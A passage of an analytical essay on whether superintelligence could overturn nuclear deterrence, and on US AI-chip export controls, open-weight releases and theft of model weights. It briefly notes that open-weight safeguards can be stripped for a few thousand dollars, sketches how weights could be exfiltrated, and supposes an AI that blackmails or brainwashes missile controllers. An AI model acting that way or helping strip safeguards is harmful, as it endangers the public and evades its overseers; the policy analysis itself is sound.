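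But those bombers stood in the open. A mouse-sized drone could not carry enough explosive to break a silo lid, which can weigh a hundred tonnes, and could not follow a submarine out to sea. Its battery would run out long before it crossed Siberia, so someone would have to smuggle it most of the way. Russia could protect its bombers with shelters and guard its bases with drones of its own. It could also smuggle weapons into its enemy's country. Fearon suggests that a state afraid of losing its deterrent might hide small nuclear devices there.

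### Mass-produced interceptors

A state with good enough missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and cites Iran's 300-missile attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped 99% of the missiles. At that rate, ten of a thousand nuclear warheads would still get through.

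Stopping nuclear missiles is also harder. The defender has less than half an hour to track objects travelling at twenty times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys built to look the same to its sensors. Winter-Levy mentions a cost of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

Pimpale's answer concerns the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

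These prices are only illustrations, but they assume a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys cost less than either. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures for Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies where research and administration account for between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Some of it might, since a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

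A state can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself, partly because it fears American missile defence.

### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could stop the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including early-warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network. They also consider it the hardest to assess, because flaws almost certainly exist but outsiders can't tell how serious they are.

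The obstacles to hacking an army are even greater for nuclear forces. The networks run different software, and the victim might mistake any test of the malware for the start of a nuclear attack. Even after a successful hack, the attacker would need to destroy the weapons before their crews restored contact. The warheads themselves are hard to hack because, as Goldstein and Salib note, they rely on old technology and have no network connection.

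Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the national command. As far as is publicly known, only the president can order a launch in the United States. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might share that authority if it feared assassination by drone.

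### Why sinking most of the submarines is not enough

Suppose a rival has eight missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 0.95 probability of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all eight is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 0.66. At 0.99 per submarine, it is about 0.92. The chance of destroying every target falls much further when there are more of them, as the table shows for a rival that also has a hundred mobile launchers.

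| Chance of destroying each target | All 8 submarines | All 8 submarines and 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 92% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The outcomes may not be independent, however, and this could help or hurt the attacker. If all eight submarines hide the same way, an AI that can find one will probably be able to find them all. In the extreme case, where the attacker sinks either every submarine or none, the chance of complete success rises to 95%, but a failure leaves all eight able to fire. But the loss of the first submarine might also warn the rest. If that reduced the attacker's chance against each of the other seven to 80%, the chance of sinking all eight would fall to about 20%.

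Nobody could measure these probabilities in advance either, because a navy can't rehearse sinking a rival's entire fleet. A president whose advisers promised a 99% chance of success against each boat would have to consider how likely they were to be wrong. A 10% chance that some unnoticed deception had made the whole system useless would reduce the overall chance of success from 92% to 83%.

An attacker with a 0.66 probability of destroying every submarine faces a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A missile defence that stopped 95% of them would let ten through. Few leaders would take that risk to gain power over a country that was not about to attack them. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, even though it faced no risk of nuclear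 retaliation.

In a crisis, a president who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway might prefer the same two-in-three chance of escaping retaliation to waiting for the enemy to fire first. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, although many scholars think a first strike that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would be useless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker.

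### Could a superintelligence find another way?

Fearon concludes that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, will not undo the main effects of nuclear weapons. He argues that more intelligence would not remove some limits on prediction. No computer can predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. Nor can it reliably calculate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has ever tried. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable for any computer, but Winter-Levy is reluctant to go that far.

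Believers in premise 3 can reply that a superintelligence might find a means nobody has foreseen. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely, and an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point accepts that it could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables enemy command systems. The history of physics gives this reply some weight. In 1900, a military planner could have given good reasons why one bomb would never destroy a city, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fission.

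Fearon answers that policy debate becomes pointless if we may assume any power that physics allows. He adds that racing to get such power first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a good argument against basing a strategy on unknown weapons, but it doesn't show that such weapons are impossible. As an exception, Fearon allows that an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the missiles might defeat deterrence, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

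Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts, and the outcome may depend on which is faster. New satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can detect them in advance. But the United States could get better at analyzing data it already collects without any visible sign. If an intelligence explosion brought that improvement within months, Russia or China might not know that its mobile launchers had become easy to find. Premise 3 is most plausible in this case, although the attacker would still need to deal with the submarines, and its leaders would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in war.

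### What states may do if they fear losing their deterrent

A state will act on what it believes about its deterrent, even if that belief is wrong. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

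The mildest response to a fear of superintelligence is to build more weapons. Liang (2026) reports that, according to US intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. China had other reasons to start this buildup, but fear of superintelligence would give it a reason to build more.

Launch on warning is more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be false. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, from the Irregular Warfare Center, warns that military AI is reducing the time available for such judgements. Pimpale notes that a missile from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and a state that expected such an attack would have a reason to let a machine decide whether to launch.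 Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But a human can be formally in charge while relying on whatever information an AI provides. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, after a report produced with AI wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN based its account on four unnamed sources. No nuclear forces were involved, but the episode suggests how an AI error could push two nuclear powers towards a clash even when humans make the decisions.

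A state might also strike before it lost its deterrent, either at its rival's forces or at the data centres where the rival was training its AI. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a government could face overwhelming pressure to do so if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even on incomplete information. Lalwani therefore wants governments to be careful when they talk about racing to a wonder weapon, because such talk could frighten a rival into taking these risks long before anyone has built one.

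## Export controls on AI chips

Premise 4 is that controls on chips and model weights can keep superintelligence from rivals and terrorists. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, which provides four years of evidence on chip controls. Throughout that time, Chinese developers have had fewer and weaker chips than American developers, but have still trained models only months behind the best.

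### Why governments control chips

AI developers need researchers, algorithms, data, electricity and chips, but only the chips come from a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. All three use American technology, which gives the US government legal power even over sales between two other countries. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can inspect them at a border, which they can't do with an algorithm sent by email.

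Developers need these chips in very large numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 988 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a developer would need about 33,000 H100s to train a model with 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 90 days. Elon Musk's company xAI had 230,000 AI chips in its Colossus data centre by June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. IFP also found that developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years, so a country that stops receiving new chips falls further behind each year.

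The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export controls, first justified them on narrower grounds than premise 4. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that advanced chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons and surveillance systems, partly through AI models. Controls could slow all of that work without keeping China from superintelligence.

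### How the rules measure a chip

BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The main threshold is 4,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Both come to exactly 4,800. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

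The H100 scores 988 × 16, or about 15,800, which is 3.3 times the threshold. The 988 is derived from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, which lists a newer chip at 2,500 trillion operations per second, 153% more than the H100. Nvidia's brochures list about twice as many operations for the H100 because they assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts only the operations the chip can do without sparsity.

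Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368, just below a second threshold of 2,400.

BIS's second threshold is for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could stay under 4,800 by selling several small chips in place of one large one. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is in the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. Chips in a lower category also need a licence for China if they have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 2.9.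 It meets neither of these tests, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just below the 2,400 threshold |
| H100 and H200 | About 988 | About 15,800 | 3.3 times the main threshold, but eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times the main threshold, and officials presume that they will refuse a licence |

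TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic. When a model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so memory speed matters more. The H20 can move 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.4 for the H100. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Tom's Hardware, however, puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI workloads, a range that reflects its weaker arithmetic. *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank IFP, argued that ignoring memory speed was a serious gap in the rules, because developers now improve their models partly by having them generate large amounts of text.

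### The rules from 2022 to the H200

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. The part on chips took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Under this rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could do the same 16-bit arithmetic as the chips they replaced. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model that first brought it wide attention.

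The second rule, of October 2023, ended this workaround by dropping the link-speed test and adding one for performance density. It also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that they could not take delivery in another country. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. In response to complaints about how little notice it gave in 2022, BIS said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

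The Biden administration went much further in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule, dated 13 January 2025 in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country, and would have controlled some model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but left it formally in place for another eighteen months.

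The Trump administration also changed its mind about particular chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling even the H20 to China would require a licence, and that summer it said it would grant some licences. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. In December 2025 the administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

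BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit partly fills the gap that the H20 exposed. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers or delay those customers' orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, exceed both limits.

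Eight months later, licensed chips were still not selling, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had meanwhile left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies abroad, which the rule had absorbed, still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that it did. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is in another country, such as Malaysia.

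### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese developer can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on a data centre in another country over the internet. This was legal for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that officials decided in 2009 that selling computing time was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014.

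BIS largely closed this route in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS chose these five countries because of a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The rule also finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights.

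The November rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. News reports disagree about the effective date, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave one 90 days away. The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already serving customers covered by the rule, which have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

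Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese developer can't train a large model on the unlicensed allowance of one data centre. It might try to combine the allowances of many. BIS counts data centres together if their operators link them into a single system, but it would have to detect the link.

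Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how much could pass through one intermediary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that one of its executives helped arrange $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion. At an illustrative price of $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips.

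Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends partly on disputed facts. Johnson describes it as a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, Nvidia has needed a licence to supply it since November 2023. If it is Singaporean, it could for most of that time buy the chips without a licence and lawfully rent them to Chinese customers. Only shipping them on to China would clearly have been smuggling. The November rule covers both the sale and the rental, but an exporter still has to know who owns its customer and whom that customer serves.

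The rule took effect the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. At their second, in Washington on 24 September, they had launched a dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) also reports no new agreement on rare earths. China dominates the supply of these metals, which American manufacturers need, so restricting them is its most obvious means of retaliation.

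### How far the controls hold China back

China makes few AI chips, and they are worse than Nvidia's. In December 2025 IFP estimated that China's output would be only 1 to 2% of American production in 2026, measured by computing power. China's best chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, had about three-quarters of the processing power and two-thirds of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H200, and its software was less reliable. Under its own plans, Huawei will not match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, more than three years after Nvidia released it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. These forecasts predate the latest rules, and production was rising. IFP cited a projection that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make 2.75 times as many Ascend processors in the last quarter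 of 2026 as in the first.

Chinese developers say that the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a technical report in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research. A company might exaggerate a shortage to make its results look more impressive, but DeepSeek gave its explanation while admitting that its model was worse.

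The gap between American and Chinese models is nevertheless small. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2026 they were still some months behind.

It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls explain. China might have caught up without them, or it might have lagged for other reasons, such as less investment. The gap would probably be larger if the controls had kept American chips out. IFP notes that Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, which they had bought before a ban, bought in weakened versions, rented abroad or smuggled. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred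 thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would be enough for four of the 33,000-chip training runs described above. Chinese developers have also narrowed the gap by training on the outputs of American models, which chip controls do not prevent.

US export controls, with four years of loopholes and reversals, have kept China months behind, not years. By the earlier calculation of how long a lead must be, a lead of months is long enough to matter for hacking but too short for the United States to field a new generation of weapons first. This record does not show what a strict, well-enforced regime would achieve.

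### Self-reliance, lost revenue and the risk of conflict

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, argues that the controls speed up the development they are meant to stop. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024), Triolo explained that Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign equipment because it was better, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from. Once Washington cut off the foreign equipment, chipmakers had to work with domestic toolmakers and help them improve, and the government coordinated the effort.

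IFP replies that Beijing decided to make its own chips long before the controls and would not stop if they ended. China's ban on the H20 supports this, since Chinese companies wanted to buy the chip. So does a Reuters report from January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to admit H200s. If the government guarantees Huawei's sales anyway, American imports don't take customers from Huawei. They add to China's total supply of chips, because Huawei's factories can't meet demand.

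This reply is good on finished AI chips but weaker against Triolo's point about factory equipment, where the controls did change what Chinese companies chose to buy. The two sides may also be discussing different periods, since controls can keep China short of chips for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in fifteen. If premise 1 is right and superintelligence arrives within years, the early shortage matters most, because a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s comes too late to affect who builds it first. If progress is slow, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply for a temporary advantage.

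The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025, after the government stopped its sales of the H20, and lost billions more in expected sales. Chip companies argue that they spend this revenue on research that keeps them ahead of Huawei. Nvidia loses less when chips are scarce, because it can sell to other buyers. IFP points out that the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips use much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so each H200 made for China could mean fewer chips for American buyers. BIS seems to have accepted this argument, given the conditions in its January rule. Nvidia profits from looser controls, and American AI laboratories such as Anthropic benefit when their Chinese competitors are short of chips, so what either says about the effects of the controls should be treated with some caution.

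The last objection is that the controls make conflict more likely. *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), by Triolo and the technology executive Alvin Graylin, argues that treating AI as a contest makes both countries less safe and hinders cooperation on shared dangers. China threatened retaliation over the new rule, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the rule to strain relations. But the controls have not so far stopped the governments from talking, and the two presidents met in November as planned. The controls could still become more dangerous if China came to believe that they would make it lose the race to superintelligence, or if being cut off from TSMC's best chips gave it less reason to keep Taiwan's factories safe.

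### What the controls achieve when algorithms improve

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that seem to weaken the case for chip controls. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute. Kaplan added that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities.

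If 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, China already has the chips to train one. Training it in 90 days would take 33,000 H100s, or about 43,000 Ascend 910Cs if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently, and somewhat more if they broke down often. A Chinese developer would still lack Anthropic's algorithms, which export controls on chips don't protect.

A simple calculation shows how algorithms erode an advantage in compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose a rival has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute but learns of every new algorithm at the same time. It can match a model of the leader's once algorithms have improved enough to make up the difference:

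delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log 6

A fivefold advantage in compute delays a rival by about 11 months, and a fiftyfold advantage by about 26 months. Each doubling of the advantage adds only a few months. At that rate, the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measured corresponds to less than a threefold difference in compute. The leader gains more time if it can keep its algorithms secret, because the rival must then discover them for itself as well.

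Kaplan still considered chips important, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and only a small part for the final training of the models it released. A developer with few chips can copy a frontier model more easily than it can discover the next advance.

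This advantage would grow if AI systems did the research themselves, since the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips available to run them. IFP estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, American research on those new chips would be roughly 10 to 18 times as fast as China's. With unlimited H200 sales to China, IFP expected the United States to gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much computing power, which would make American research at most about four times as fast. On these figures, the controls can do little to stop China from training a model like today's, but they could slow it down a great deal in an intelligence explosion if they block both Nvidia's sales to China and smuggling.

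## Open-weight models, theft and copying as routes to rival states

Chip controls slow a rival that has to train its own models, but a rival that obtains a finished American model needs chips only to run it. The rival can download the weights if the developer publishes them. Otherwise, it can try to steal them, or train a copy on the answers the model gives to customers. For premise 4 to hold, the United States has to block all of these routes.

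### Why a release is hard to control

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control who has access and improve the safeguards on every copy.

Safeguards built into an open-weight model offer little protection. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It noted that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well these work against ordinary users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says that removing the safeguards from a newer Zhipu model costs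 a few thousand dollars.

An open-weight release also spares the rival the cost of training. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each H100, a 90-day run on 33,000 chips costs about $140 million, and the experiments leading up to it may cost much more. Large Chinese companies can afford this, but the cost could prevent a poorer state from training a frontier model.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues, against the common view, that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could be enforced. The US government could order cloud companies and sites that host model weights, such as Hugging Face, to remove it. That would deter most businesses from using it, but a foreign state needs only one copy and can run it in its own data centres.

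### How Chinese military researchers used Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's open-weight model Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They started from an early version with 13 billion weights and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this.

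Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised but had no way to stop it. Meta also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

The episode shows that a licence does not restrain a foreign army. But it is weak evidence of a military gain, because the model was small and old, and the researchers' paper did not show that anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Chinese companies were also borrowing from American releases at the time. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites Yi-34B, whose design was almost identical to that of Llama 2.

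Two years later the Chinese army had good domestic models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the House investigation found the army using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises. The investigation also found from procurement records that the army had sought servers to run such models for a command system. People with links to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, though the investigation did not establish what they discussed. An army with such models would gain nothing from another release like Llama's in 2024.

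### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models, which are American. Estimates vary with the skill tested. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. Its later results, collected in *Open-weight models*, show longer lags on more specialised tests. The American government estimates a lag of eight months for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

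| Who measured it | Skill | Date published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | General index | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

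The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with other leading models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. But the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least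 four months behind overall, and probably six.

### What a release gives a rival

A rival gains from a release only if the model is better than what it already has. If the rival's best model is six months behind the frontier, and an American developer publishes a frontier model on the day it is ready, the rival gains six months. If the developer waits four months, the rival gains two, and if the developer waits six months or more, the rival gains nothing.

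Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough estimate of how far the release of a real model's weights would have advanced China. Its average gap of 8 points corresponded to four months, so 2 points represent about one month. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 151.6. If that was the best model China had, releasing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, would have moved China forward by a little over three months. Releasing those of Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, would have moved it forward by less than two. OpenAI had already released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but that model scored 140.8 and could no longer help China catch up. The margins of error are several points wide, so the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark could easily be wrong by a couple of months.

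An American decision not to release a frontier model therefore delays China by a few months, which can be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a similar tool. The committee concludes that Chinese models no longer remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, and Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October. The gap has changed less than the abilities of a model that is six months old.

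States without strong AI developers of their own, such as North Korea, can download Chinese models too, so American restraint delays them by only the same few months. If China stopped publishing its best models, American releases would become the best source for every state other than the US and China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech but also for "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

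The case against release is much stronger for a model far ahead of the rest, even if its lead is only six months. Once AI makes research ten times faster, six months contain five years of progress at today's pace. A developer that published the weights of an automated AI researcher would also give its rivals the means to make the next advance. The United States would then have only its larger supply of chips and any secret discoveries to keep it ahead. Allowing releases can therefore be sensible for the models of 2026 but reckless for the first model that can run an intelligence explosion.

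### Stealing the weights

A ban on releasing a model's weights does not stop a rival from stealing them. Reflection AI's Beam, an American open-weight model from October 2026, has 501 billion weights (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). At one byte per weight, a model of that size would take up about half a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take almost five days, giving security staff more time to notice.

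*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
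| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading cyber power's routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading cyber power's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

China would surely make stealing a superintelligence a top priority, so premise 4 ultimately depends on SL5 security. RAND's researchers thought that no laboratory could reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

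The laboratories' own statements in 2025 fell well short of that. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May, including by limiting outgoing traffic. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations, which roughly matches SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended higher RAND levels for models that could speed up AI research, but this doesn't show that the company had reached those levels.

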